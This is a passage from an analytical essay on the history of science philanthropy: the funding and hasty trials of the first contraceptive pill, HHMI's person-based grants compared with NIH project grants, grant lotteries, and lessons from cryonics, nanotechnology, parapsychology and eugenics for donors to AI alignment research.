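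Rockefeller money funded much of this field. The National Research Council set up the Committee for Research in Problems of Sex in 1922, with funds at first from the Bureau of Social Hygiene, a Rockefeller agency. After 1933 the Committee relied on the Rockefeller Foundation, whose short-lived "psychobiology" programme also included hormones. Rockefeller Archive Center's *Funding a Sexual Revolution* describes the Committee as cautious, preferring animal studies until it backed Alfred Kinsey's surveys of human sexual behaviour in 1941. That caution suited the eventual pill, since early hormone research depended on animals.

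The National Academy of Sciences' *Committee for Research in Problems of Sex, 1920-1965* lists Corner as a grantee from 1926 to 1928, Rock in 1940 and 1941, and Pincus from 1940 to 1943. It also lists Fuller Albright, who in 1945 proposed "birth control by hormone therapy". The Committee funded the right people early, but the list, like the count of Weaver's laureates, cannot show what they would have done without the money. The Foundation stopped funding sex research in 1954, the year after McCormick began. By then Weaver oversaw the grant, and he vehemently opposed paying for Kinsey's work.

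Chemists had meanwhile solved the problem of cost. Russell Marker worked out how to make progesterone from a Mexican plant root and helped start a company, Syntex, to sell it. The price fell from $18 a gram in 1945 to 48 cents in 1952. Rock's early volunteers took 300 milligrams a day for twenty days of each cycle, a total of six grams, which would have cost $108 at the 1945 price and $2.88 at the 1952 price. In 1951 and 1952, chemists at Syntex and Searle also made synthetic versions that worked by mouth in much smaller doses. Neither company was developing its version as a contraceptive.

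### From Boston to Puerto Rico

Rock had been giving a combination of hormones to infertile patients in Boston. He thought many of them had an underdeveloped womb and Fallopian tubes, and that higher hormone levels would make these grow. At Pincus's suggestion he switched to progesterone alone, from day 5 to day 24 of the cycle. *The Hormonal Control of Ovulation and Early Development* (1958) explains that this schedule covered at least 98% of possible ovulation times and kept the cycle close to its normal length. But tests on some women gave contradictory results about whether they had ovulated, and the dose was impractically large.

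Pincus then asked drug companies for alternatives. The best two were Syntex's norethindrone and Searle's norethynodrel. In the tests with Rock, 20 milligrams of norethynodrel a day was enough to prevent ovulation. Pincus chose it partly because the Syntex compound showed slight masculinising effects in animals, though he had also been a paid consultant to Searle for years.

Just before the large trials, the team noticed that one batch of the drug caused bleeding between periods and another did not. The better batch was contaminated with mestranol, a form of oestrogen, the other main female sex hormone. The researchers had Searle add a small amount of mestranol to every tablet. Junod and Marks (2002) report in *Women's Trials* that investigators realised only later that the oestrogen was crucial in suppressing ovulation. The team therefore began testing the pill on hundreds of women without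 understanding what its main ingredients did.

The trials began in a San Juan housing project in April 1956. Puerto Rico had birth-control clinics, a government worried about population growth, and residents who seldom moved away. Each tablet contained 9.85 milligrams of norethynodrel, a progestogen, and 150 micrograms of mestranol, an oestrogen. Modern pills have at most 3 milligrams of progestogen and 20 to 50 micrograms of oestrogen, according to *Combined Oral Contraceptives and the Risk of Thrombosis*. EBSCO's *Birth Control Pills Are Tested in Puerto Rico* describes a 1956 study of 221 women in which nobody who took the pill as prescribed became pregnant. In later data from four trials, women who missed no tablets had 0.2 pregnancies per 100 women per year, compared with 43.3 for women who missed six to nineteen.

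Searle first applied for approval to treat menstrual disorders and infertility, which the FDA granted on 10 June 1957. Doctors could prescribe the drug for other purposes, and an estimated 500,000 American women had taken it by 1959. The FDA approved it as a contraceptive on 23 June 1960. The FDA's reviewer was a gynaecologist still finishing his training, so the agency also sent a questionnaire to 75 specialists and interviewed Edward Tyler, a Los Angeles doctor who had raised serious concerns in 1958 but had since dropped them. The agency advised doctors to limit prescriptions to two years.

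### Consent and side effects

Edris Rice-Wray, who managed the first trial, told Pincus that the pill was completely effective if women took it properly, but that 17% of them had complaints, including nausea, dizziness and headaches. At least 20% of the women in Puerto Rico gave up the drug because of side effects, and in Los Angeles 66% did. Most of the Puerto Rican women had relied on sterilisation or abortion to limit their families, so they had more reason to put up with the pill, and their lower dropout rate need not mean that it made them less ill. Junod and Marks write that officials believed Pincus's group tended to treat side effects as a nuisance in research designed to show that the drug worked.

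Accounts of what the women knew conflict. American Heritage, relying on members of Pincus's team, says that staff warned each volunteer of unpleasant effects and a remote chance of permanent or fatal harm. Blakemore, writing for History.com, says the women agreed out of desperation and without full disclosure, and that the researchers also tested the drug on patients in mental asylums without consent. The team's memories may be accurate for some of the women in San Juan, but they do not rebut the allegation about the asylums. Until 1962, American law did not require doctors to tell patients that a drug was experimental. A slower trial under the same rules could have treated its subjects just as badly, so haste does not explain these failures well.

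### Blood clots and the cost of haste

In November 1961 a British doctor reported that a young woman taking the pill had died of a blood clot. By August 1962 the FDA knew of 26 women with clots, six of whom had died. British researchers established the link later in the decade and estimated that about one user in 2,000 had a clot serious enough to need hospital treatment. American Heritage puts the risk for users at nine times that of other women. Junod (1998) wrote in *FDA's Approval of the First Oral Contraceptive, Enovid* that nobody had anticipated this danger. Although she was the FDA's own historian, the numbers largely support her claim.

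The 897 women in Searle's data had taken the pill for 801.6 woman-years. If we read one in 2,000 as a yearly risk, the expected number of serious clots in the trials was 0.4. The chance of seeing even one was about one in three, and doctors would probably have dismissed a single case as coincidence. Running the same trials for another year or two would have changed little.

Reports from doctors who were already prescribing the drug could have changed much more. If the 500,000 women who had taken it by 1959 did so for an average of three months, they should have had about 60 serious clots, compared with about seven without the drug. Nobody was counting, because companies did not have to send the FDA regular reports on drugs already on sale until after the 1962 law. Blakemore notes that three women died during the trials and that nobody performed autopsies, which could have shown whether clots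 killed them. The women probably died of something else, since clots should have caused far fewer than one death in trials of that size.

Haste did more harm through the dose, which Rock had set high to make sure that no subject became pregnant. Studies in Puerto Rico and Japan later showed that a quarter of the norethynodrel was enough, and lower doses of oestrogen carry less risk of clots. Searle could have found the best dose before it applied for approval. When it asked the FDA to consider three strengths together, the agency insisted on approving the strongest first, because the weaker ones caused more irregular bleeding and might have been less reliable. The British Family Planning Association ran its own trials to find the lowest effective dose, and in June 1961 it approved a pill of half the American strength. This suggests that finding a better starting dose would have delayed the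 pill by about a year.

The pill also carried a risk of fatal blood clots. American Heritage reports that clots killed 1.3 to 3.4 of every 100,000 pill users a year, depending on age, while clots caused by pregnancy killed 30 of every 100,000 women a year. The pill therefore lowered the risk for women who would otherwise have become pregnant, but not for those who could have relied on a diaphragm.

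### What made a short push possible

McCormick's money probably brought the pill forward by several years. Syntex and Searle had suitable compounds by 1952 but feared the market, and the public bodies that might have paid for trials were afraid of the subject. Seven companies had approved pills by 1965, so somebody would presumably have developed one eventually. Mary Lasker, another wealthy supporter of medical research, said in an interview held by Columbia University Libraries (2006) that she would very much have liked to be involved. McCormick's advantage was that she was willing to act in 1953.

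The same determination would have achieved much less twenty years earlier. A donor who consulted Sanger in 1934 might well have funded the spermatoxin. One who chose progesterone instead would have found it scarce, very expensive and of little use by mouth. The older research cost at least as much as the later push for the pill. The Rockefeller Foundation's *A grants program aimed at a better understanding of reproductive biology* records more than $1 million for the Committee and another $1 million for research on reproductive hormones at five universities. Some of the Committee's money went to Kinsey, but these sums exclude spending by other funders and the drug companies.

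McCormick's goal was also unusually easy to test. Rock could tell within months whether a drug prevented ovulation, and researchers could count pregnancies in a field trial within a year. Long-term safety had no such quick test, and the project handled it badly. Alignment agendas that produce results quickly risk the same failure. A donor who copies McCormick should expect fast progress on whatever trials can measure, and should separately fund a search for harms the trials would miss.

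## The Howard Hughes Medical Institute and funding people instead of projects

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which the aviator Howard Hughes founded in 1953, chooses biomedical scientists and lets them set their own goals, whereas McCormick chose a goal and paid one laboratory to reach it. HHMI is the best-known private example of funding people instead of projects. In 2011 three economists estimated that an HHMI appointment nearly doubled a scientist's output of very highly cited papers, and reformers often cite this result in favor of the approach. But HHMI picks from a field that already largely agrees on what good work looks like, and donors to an immature field can't rely on such agreement.

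### Appointment, renewal and exit

HHMI investigators stay at their universities but become employees of the Institute. HHMI pays their salaries and research budgets for seven years and can renew the appointment indefinitely. *Howard Hughes Medical Institute to limit eligible universities for Investigator Program* (Montanari, 2024) put the support at about $11 million per investigator over that term. In return, HHMI's *Administrative Service Leadership Roles and Salary Supplementation* requires investigators to spend 75% of their professional time on research.

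HHMI accepts few applicants. In 2013, a panel of senior biomedical researchers cut 1,155 applicants to 59, heard a short talk from each, and chose 27, or 2.3% of those who applied. Jack Dixon, then HHMI's chief scientific officer, said nobody could know whether someone's research would prove transformative in 15 or 20 years, so the Institute picked the best people it could find and gave them stable support. In a later round it chose 19 of 675. The American Society for Cell Biology reported that those 19 were the first to get seven-year terms instead of five-year ones.

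In one round, HHMI required applicants to have more than five years of professional experience after training and an active national research grant that had passed peer review, according to UT Dallas' *Investigator Program*. HHMI was therefore choosing among people whom other funders' reviewers had already approved. Its application asks for less detail than those other funders' applications. UC Davis' *Final HHMI workshop summarized Q and A* reports that panelists at a workshop on a related HHMI programme for younger scientists advised applicants to describe two or three broad directions and write as though the money were already unrestricted.

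At renewal, a panel of distinguished scientists assesses the investigator's work and HHMI's scientific leaders decide. Under HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*, anyone who fails gets two more years of full salary and an unchanged laboratory budget, so a new appointee can usually count on about nine years of funding. Investigators who have passed two reviews can ask to skip the next one and leave after up to five more years. The two-year phase-out is expensive, at about $3 million based on $11 million per seven years, but it lets investigators take risks without having to close their laboratories as soon as the work fails.

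### The NIH project grant

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of research, mostly pays for specified projects. At least three reviewers assess each application and score it from 1 to 9. A panel then discusses roughly the better-scoring half and averages its members' scores (NIH, 2026). NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* reports more than 35,000 applications for a single round, and most panels will discuss only 30% to 35% of theirs.

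Mike Lauer ran the NIH's external grants from 2015 and now campaigns for reform. In Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?*, he says a typical application is 100 to 150 pages long, and the research plan takes up about twelve of them. Surveys found that about 45% of the time scientists spend on federally funded research goes to administrative requirements. Lauer says the NIH funded about 60% of applications in the 1950s and 10% in 2025. *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* (Berg, 2026) shows that the success rate fell from above 30% to about 20% soon after the budget stopped growing in 2003, because applications kept increasing. The number of project grants fell in both 2025 and 2026, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026).

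Lauer traces the project grant to cost-cutting at the Rockefeller Foundation during the Depression, when Weaver adopted it. But for about fifteen years the NIH hardly held scientists to their projects, and they could spend the money more or less as they liked. Then a congressman, Lawrence Fountain, who wanted tighter control of public money, objected that grantees could change an approved project at will. *Taking Stock*, Sampat's history of NIH funding and review of research on it, notes that Fountain said little about whether the science had suffered. A private foundation doesn't have to satisfy a congressional committee, so it can more easily give scientists the freedom that the NIH stopped allowing.

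### Why tolerating failure might help

Gustavo Manso, one of the three economists, had set out the theory in *Motivating Innovation*. Suppose a scientist has two grant terms and a familiar method that succeeds half the time. A new method has a 40% chance of being sound, in which case it always succeeds. Otherwise it always fails. Using the familiar method twice produces one success on average. Trying the new method first, and returning to the familiar one only if it fails, produces an average of 0.4 successes in the first term and 0.7 in the second, or 1.1 in total, so the funder should want the scientist to try the new method first.

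If the funder renews only people who succeed in the first term, though, the scientist has a 40% chance of keeping the laboratory with the new method and a 50% chance with the familiar one. A scientist worried about losing the laboratory will choose the familiar method. Ignoring early failure removes that pressure, but it also protects people who do nothing. Manso's solution is to combine early tolerance with large rewards for later success. HHMI's long terms, generous exit support and demanding renewal reviews fit this fairly well. The scheme depends on the funder recognising later success.

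### The comparison with prize winners

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested the theory on 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s. Appointments then lasted five years, and HHMI usually renewed them at least once. Because HHMI chose people who were already outstanding, the study compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes rather than with ordinary NIH grantees. These winners, from the Pew, Searle, Beckman, Packard and Rita Allen programmes, worked in similar fields and mostly depended on NIH grants afterwards.

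The groups still differed, so the economists estimated each scientist's probability of an HHMI appointment from their record, including past publications and funding. They gave more weight to prize winners with a higher estimated probability. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date. This comparison removes the effect of any fixed advantage, such as an HHMI scientist's having always published more.

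Azoulay and colleagues estimated that an appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number in the most cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more "flops", papers that were cited less, after adjusting for age, than any they had written before their appointment. The economists measured changes of direction using the subject keywords that librarians attach to biomedical papers. HHMI scientists moved further from their earlier keywords and took up newer ones. The economists concluded that the programme seemed to lead scientists into new lines of research.

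The rise in flops supports the theory less than it seems to. If output rose by 39% and flops by 35%, the share of papers that flopped barely changed. The share that reached the top 1% rose by about 41% (1.96 divided by 1.39). These are rough ratios of separate estimates, but they suggest that HHMI scientists wrote more flops mainly because they wrote more papers. If they took bigger risks, their papers were still no more likely to flop. The shift in keywords is better evidence of exploration.

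### Promise, money and prestige

The panels that chose HHMI's investigators could see things that a publication record doesn't show, such as an unpublished result or a technique that was just starting to work. The weighting can't correct for this, and neither can the comparison of changes, because a scientist with such a result was about to improve anyway. The bias could be large. Suppose half of the HHMI group were about to write highly cited papers at three times the usual rate, compared with a tenth of the prize winners. The HHMI group would then have produced 67% more of those papers with no help from the Institute. Azoulay and colleagues cite the flops as evidence against this explanation, since scientists HHMI had merely spotted early should have flopped less often. This is some evidence, but it is weaker when the flops are measured per paper.

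HHMI investigators also had more money. Today an investigator gets $11 million over seven years, or about $1.6 million a year. That is 2.6 times the average NIH project grant in 2024, which Lauer puts at roughly $600,000. The gap in total funding is uncertain, because NIH scientists often hold several grants and HHMI investigators can hold NIH grants too. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013), a study of Canadian researchers, found that scientific impact rose less than proportionally with funding. If that holds in biomedicine, bigger budgets probably explain only part of the 96%, and HHMI may have got fewer highly cited papers per dollar than the NIH. The 2011 study doesn't settle whether it did.

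Prestige is less of a problem than one might expect. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014), Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang examined papers that HHMI scientists had published before their appointment. The appointment couldn't have improved those papers, so any jump in citations had to come from the author's new status. They found only a small, short-lived increase. Prestige could still have helped in other ways, such as by attracting better students.

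Even if the whole effect is real, it comes from the combination of money, time, freedom, feedback and reputation. A donor who can offer only freedom has no estimate of what that would achieve alone.

### Later evidence on funding people

Studies with better designs have found smaller effects, though of different programmes. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared NIH applicants who scored just well enough to get funding with those who narrowly missed it. The two groups should be nearly alike, so unseen differences in promise should explain little of any gap between them. A postdoctoral fellowship, which supports a person early in a career, led to about one extra publication over five years, an increase of 20%. A standard research grant also led to about one extra publication, but this was an increase of only 7%, presumably in part because many rejected applicants found money elsewhere. These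 results provide little evidence about breakthroughs, but they show that funding can have a small counterfactual impact when rejected scientists can turn to other funders.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham tried to isolate the effect of a grant's length by asking a large sample of American academics how they would use hypothetical grants of varying size and duration. Longer grants made people more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure, and the effects were small. The academics were also very reluctant to give up money for more time. Stated intentions are weak evidence, but these suggest that a long grant does little to encourage risk without a secure job, and HHMI provides both.

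Jian Wang, You-Na Lee and John Walsh (2018) compared papers from Japan supported by competitive project grants with those supported by the steady internal funds that universities pass on to their staff. The papers from project grants were more novel on average, but steady funds seemed to do better for junior researchers and women. The most established researchers may have enough standing to win project money for unusual ideas, while others need funding that doesn't depend on a panel's approval.

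Funders have moved towards HHMI's approach without waiting for firmer evidence. Sampat says the 2011 study helped fuel calls for the NIH to fund people, though the study had warned that a large public agency might find such flexibility harder. In 2026 NIH's *Generation Discovery* announced plans to hire 100 early-career scientists for its own laboratories over three years and invited them to "get off the grant treadmill". In September the Packard Foundation (2026) raised its flexible fellowships to more than $1 million each. The prize winners in the 2011 study's control group included Packard fellows, so that group also had some person-based funding, although less than HHMI's. If this biased the result, it would have made the study understate the benefit of freedom.

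### How well reviewers predict success

The case for funding people partly depends on how badly panels judge projects. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer related patents. This held after they controlled for the applicant's record and institution, so the reviewers had noticed something beyond reputation. Sampat calls this the strongest evidence that NIH review works.

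The study covers only grants that the NIH funded, including many from decades when it could afford to fund applications with mediocre scores. When Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2016, they found that scores predicted much less among the best-rated applications, where nearly all the competition now takes place. In a 2018 experiment, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications that the NIH had eventually funded, and found essentially no agreement among reviewers of the same application. Reviewers can apparently tell good proposals from poor ones but can't identify the best of the good ones.

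Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 150 short proposals to 142 medical researchers for review and found that they gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. The reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the faults.

The NIH has accepted some of this criticism. In late 2025 it announced that its institutes would stop relying on score cut-offs (NIH, 2025), and in August 2026 it proposed to stop releasing overall scores. Programme staff would learn only whether an application fell in the top quarter, the second quarter or the bottom half, and would then choose among the top applications with the agency's priorities in mind. In its notice, the NIH wrote that scores have "imperfect discriminative ability". The change brings the NIH closer to Weaver's way of working, and it assumes that staff can make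 distinctions that the panels could not.

### Drawing lots

A partial lottery is the other way to deal with near-ties. Reviewers remove the weak proposals, sometimes fund a few outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done this since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany tried it from 2017, the Swiss National Science Foundation adopted it to break ties, and the British Academy began a trial with its small grants in 2022.

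Applicants seem to accept lotteries for risky research. Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed people who had applied to the New Zealand council and found that 63% favoured a lottery for Explorer Grants and 25% opposed it. For other types of grant, 40% were in favour. Advocates also hope that lotteries will save effort. Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom (2019) showed with a mathematical model that when few proposals can win, scientists may waste as much effort on applications as the funded research is worth. But most of the New Zealand applicants said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications.

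None of these trials has shown that lotteries produce better or worse science. Lotteries create a fair comparison because only chance separates winners from losers, but the trials are small and breakthroughs are rare. A funder would need about 430 winners and 430 losers to reliably detect a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of scientists who make a major discovery, but HHMI's 2013 round had only 59 semifinalists.

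A lottery also needs reviewers who can agree on which proposals are good enough to enter. If the reviewers all come from one school of thought, they could exclude proposals from rival schools before the draw.

### Recognising talent in an immature field

Biomedical scientists argue about which problems matter, but they can usually agree that a colleague has purified a protein or identified a gene. After ten years, a good researcher has a record that even rivals must respect, and HHMI's panels start from that record. Without one, selectors have to judge people by how clearly they talk, how sure they sound and who vouches for them. These impressions carry some information, but they favour people who resemble the selectors. Donors who make small personal grants to alignment researchers face the same difficulty.

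Connections may matter even in biomedicine. Cory Miller, a neuroscientist outside the programme, told Montanari that the vast majority of HHMI investigators had trained in another investigator's laboratory. In 2024, Montanari counted 22 investigators at Stanford and 21 at Berkeley, and the Institute was planning to exclude well-represented universities from its next competition. This doesn't prove favouritism, since the best students presumably seek out the best laboratories. In a separate study, Li found that NIH applicants benefit when a reviewer works on a closely related subject, but that such reviewers are also better informed. In Sampat's summary, the extra information outweighed the bias. In an immature field, the bias could easily outweigh the information, because a reviewer from the applicant's school of thought would have the same loyalty but less settled knowledge.

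In the 2014 study of prestige, citations increased more when the quality of a paper was uncertain and when the scientist had been less well known. Both conditions are common in a field with few settled results, so a donor's fellowship could create much of the reputation that the donor later treats as grounds for renewal.

Deciding whether to renew a researcher's funding may be harder than choosing whom to fund. HHMI can wait seven years because its reviewers will then have evidence that most biologists accept. The Guggenheims supported Goddard for about as long without an independent check on his work, and he gave them private reports and rockets that flew only to low altitudes. A high citation count would be weaker evidence in an immature field, where it might show only that one school of thought is large.

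None of this makes project grants a better choice in an immature field. Reviewers of a project must judge the applicant as well as a plan, and the plan is least useful when nobody knows which problems are the right ones. Manso's theory suggests that freedom to change course is especially valuable then. But the less mature the field, the harder it is for donors to choose reliably whom to give that freedom. It helps somewhat to judge candidates by the standards of a mature neighbouring field. The Rockefeller Foundation could see that Delbrück was a capable physicist before anyone could judge his biology, although Wrinch, a trained mathematician, also had credentials from outside biology.

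Donors who are unsure which researchers to choose also have a reason to make each award smaller without making it shorter. For the $11 million that HHMI spends on one investigator's seven-year term, a donor could pay seven researchers $200,000 a year for the same period and have more than $1 million left over. An award of that size would not run a biology laboratory, but it could support a theorist, and the donor's success would not depend on having chosen any one researcher well.

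## Nanotechnology, cryonics, parapsychology and eugenics

HHMI can give scientists years of freedom because biologists can usually tell afterwards whether the work was good. Donors to four other fields lacked such a check or ignored it. Cryonics is the preservation of dead people at very low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a plan to build things atom by atom with tiny machines. Neither field has grown much in decades. Parapsychology, the study of telepathy and other supposed psychic powers, got a university laboratory, where two teenage magicians fooled the researchers. Eugenics, the attempt to improve human populations by controlling who has children, grew fast, and American states used it to justify sterilising people against their will.

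### A funder's study of new fields

Open Philanthropy studied some of this history partly to plan its own spending on risks from advanced AI. Luke Muehlhauser reported the results in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He collected candidate cases from earlier research on philanthropy, a published almanac of American giving and his colleagues' suggestions. He favoured cases that had helpful sources and resembled the AI-risk field as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016. He examined bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other fields quickly, and warned that his impressions of the other fields were even more likely to be wrong.

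His main finding was that most of the obvious ways for donors to build a new academic field, such as funding workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, have been tried and often work. He also found that fields differ greatly in who funded them, how closely the donors directed the work, and how much of the growth came from outside events.

"Work" here means growth, which is the weakest kind of success a donor can claim. The finding is probably too optimistic, because collections of philanthropic history over-represent fields that survived. Most of his cases were not sciences, so his study is better evidence about how to spread ideas than about how to produce knowledge. *New Report on Early Field Growth* (2017), his summary, lists eight cases, including neoliberalism, animal advocacy and the conservative legal movement. Only geriatrics, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology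 depend mainly on scientific or medical research, and two of those three are his examples of failure.

### Publicity before results

Eric Drexler, the founder of molecular nanotechnology, imagined mobile "assemblers" that would bond atoms together precisely enough to build almost anything the laws of nature allow. Advocates have promoted the idea since the mid-1980s. Cryonics began in the 1960s, and over the next half-century companies such as Alcor preserved only about 250 people. Muehlhauser says that philanthropists largely sustained both fields.

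He noticed that the early advocates of both fields had made the same mistakes. They wrote for a popular audience before doing much technical work. The publicity irritated chemists and cryobiologists (who study the effects of cold on living things), some of whom wrongly suspected that it had brought the advocates a lot of money. The advocates were also dismissive of these neighbouring sciences. The scientists responded by shutting them out, so both fields lost their most natural source of recruits and research funding.

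The cryonics quarrel was especially bitter. According to the cryonicist Mike Darwin, whose account Muehlhauser summarises, cryobiologists repeatedly called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also changed their professional societies' bylaws to keep cryonicists out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. Darwin belonged to one side, so he may have exaggerated. In nanotechnology, the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is work of that kind.

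A simpler explanation is that the fields' central claims were weak. Muehlhauser accepts that this might account for all of the slow growth, and says he is very uncertain whether the quarrels made any difference. This explanation probably deserves more weight than he gives it. Nobody had revived a preserved person or built a general-purpose assembler, so a young chemist who knew nothing about the quarrels still had good reason to work on something else. The two explanations also overlap, since scientists resent publicity more when they think the claims are false.

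The quarrels may have harmed the fields' growth less than they harmed donors' ability to learn about them. Cryobiologists can test whether tissue survives cooling with its structure intact, and chemists can test whether a device can put a particular atom where its designer wants it. Donors needed these scientists' help to judge whether the larger claims were plausible, but the advocates had made enemies of the scientists.

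### Why bioethics grew

Bioethicists also annoyed an established profession, but their field flourished. In the 1960s and 1970s, theologians and philosophers took up moral questions raised by heart transplants and by scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, which most American doctors saw as a distraction from medicine. The Rockefeller Foundation, John D. Rockefeller III and others paid for the Hastings Center, founded in 1969. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation funded an institute that within three years had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Muehlhauser estimates that $10 million to $20 million, spent from the late 1960s through the 1970s, probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics.

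In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% did. Doctors had published no textbooks for such courses, so teachers used one by members of the Kennedy Institute. Bioethicists were also available when courts and government commissions wanted experts.

Many doctors resented this but could do little about it, because philosophers could write about consent without a doctor's laboratory or storage vessels. Cryonicists, by contrast, needed help from the people they had offended. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, says European hospitals had the same new technologies, but medical societies there kept their authority over ethics and bioethicists remained second-tier authorities. If Baker is right, the gap in ethical authority that American doctors left mattered at least as much as the money. Muehlhauser's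 impression is that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, though he says it is hard to know.

Bioethics also did not depend on an experiment that could fail. Courts and medical schools could adopt its principles without anyone first showing that they were correct, and people still argue about whether the change was for the better. Donors can therefore learn from its success to look for unmet demand, but they can learn little from it about how to fund a science whose main claim may be false.

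### McDonnell's laboratory and Randi's magicians

In 1979 James McDonnell, chairman of the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas and an enthusiast for the paranormal, gave Washington University in St. Louis $500,000 for a psychical research laboratory. *Project Alpha*, in the Skeptic's Dictionary, and Peter Phillips, the laboratory's former director, give rather different accounts of what followed. In *The Project Alpha Papers* (Storm and Phillips, 2015), Phillips says the laboratory had a five-year term. Phillips was interested in people who seemed to bend metal with their minds.

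The magician James Randi sent Phillips two young men, Steve Shaw and Mike Edwards, who were 18 and 17 when the project began. They posed as psychics and faked their effects, often by simple misdirection. Randi also offered the laboratory free advice on how to prevent cheating, though he doubted that the staff would take it. At a parapsychologists' convention in August 1981, the staff presented apparent psychic effects and showed a film of them. Phillips says the film began with a statement that the staff did not claim the effects were real and wanted advice on how to do better. By then the staff had talked to Randi and heard a rumour that the young men were tricksters. They tightened their controls, saw no psychic effects, and stopped working with the two men in 1982. Randi announced the hoax in January 1983.

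The Skeptic's Dictionary says the magicians fooled the scientists for four years. Phillips has a reputation to defend, but his dates are more convincing. His staff reported the controlled tests at a convention in August 1982, five months before Randi's announcement. He complains, with some justice, that Randi's admirers dwell on the early errors and leave out the later work. But the staff imposed strict controls only after an outsider pressed them. They needed a magician, since physicists aren't trained to spot sleight of hand.

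Phillips had deliberately let the subjects show what they could do before he restricted them. The science writer Martin Gardner, one of Randi's allies, thought an experimenter should suspect every supposed psychic from the start. Another commentator, L. Lasagna, sided with Phillips, saying he would "rather err occasionally than miss a real live miracle". Lasagna's policy is reasonable if a strict test follows within weeks, but in St. Louis the strict test came only after about two years.

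When the controlled tests found nothing, McDonnell's gift had roughly two years left, and about $200,000 if spending had been even. Spending the rest wasn't necessarily a waste, because two impostors prove nothing about anybody else. But a believer can use the same reasoning to dismiss any failed test by blaming the choice of subjects. In 2012 Phillips was still praising newer parapsychology experiments as "important work".

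Randi's foundation later offered a prize instead. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *The One Million Dollar Paranormal Challenge*, it promised a million dollars to anyone who could demonstrate a psychic power under satisfactory observation. The foundation said that more than 1,000 people applied. None succeeded, and it withdrew the offer in 2015. Such a prize costs a donor little when the claim is false. It suits people who claim to already have a psychic power, but it wouldn't help honest researchers who need ten years of support before they have anything to demonstrate.

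### The Eugenics Record Office

The biologist Charles Davenport already had Carnegie money for a research station at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, when he approached Mary Harriman, a railway magnate's widow. In 1910 she gave him $10,000 to start a Eugenics Record Office, according to Eugenics Archive's *Eugenics Record Office (ERO)*. She supported it until 1918, when the Carnegie Institution of Washington took it over with an endowment from her. DNA Learning Center's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (2)* puts the endowment at $500,000, but a *Eulogy on death of Mrs. Harriman* mentions $300,000 in cash. The larger figure may include the land and buildings. The Office's gross cost over 29 years was a little more than $1 million, according to the closing accounts in *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (6)*.

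Anyone who judged the field by its growth would have thought this money extremely well spent. *When Harvard Said No to Eugenics* (Lombardo, 2014) reports that nearly 400 American colleges and universities offered courses in eugenics between 1907 and 1927. Twenty-six states passed sterilisation laws in those years. The field had journals, international congresses and trained field workers. Harry Laughlin, the Office's superintendent, wrote a model sterilisation law, on which Virginia partly based its own. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in *Buck v. Bell*, and the state sterilised Carrie Buck, a young woman it had classed as "feebleminded". American states eventually sterilised about 60,000 people. The Office wasn't responsible for all of this, since Indiana had passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, before the Office existed.

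The science was poor. Davenport held that a single recessive gene caused "feeblemindedness". A recessive trait appears only in people who inherit the gene from both parents, so about one in four children of two unaffected carriers should have it. When investigators called a child of two normal parents feebleminded, they assumed that both parents were carriers. They then searched the family's history for other relatives who might fit, often relying on gossip. This procedure could make almost any family appear to confirm the theory. Davenport also proposed a gene for love of the sea, to explain why naval careers so often ran in families.

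Laughlin's statistics were no better. In 1921 he surveyed prisons to show that immigrants from southern and eastern Europe had an inherited tendency to crime, but he compared each nationality's share of prisoners with its share of the population in the 1910 census. Suppose a group had grown from 4% of the population in 1910 to 6% in 1921, and made up 6% of prisoners. Its members were then no more likely than anyone else to be in prison, but Laughlin's method would have made them look 50% more criminal. He defended using the old census by arguing that immigrants take time to be caught and imprisoned. He presented his results to Congress, which severely restricted immigration from those regions in 1924.

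### What a donor could have known

Scientists criticised this work from early on. *Eugenics and Modern Biology* (2011), by the historian Garland Allen, describes how in 1913 David Heron of the Galton Laboratory in London accused Davenport and his colleagues of "extraordinary carelessness". Heron found text that did not match the tables, and ratios that did not fit the theory as claimed. Heron's laboratory distrusted the genetic theory that Davenport used, so a donor might have put the criticism down to rivalry. Harriman could have asked any careful statistician to check Heron's examples, because comparing a table with the text does not require a theory of heredity.

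Others objected to the eugenicists' methods. In 1916 the anthropologist Franz Boas complained that eugenicists had assumed most traits were inherited instead of first finding out which ones were. In 1924 Joseph Gilman, a professor of business administration, criticized Laughlin's prison figures because they were not adjusted for age or sex, although most prisoners were young men and immigrants were more often male. The geneticist T. H. Morgan pointed out in 1925 that families share living conditions as well as genes, and that nobody had defined feeblemindedness well enough to study its inheritance.

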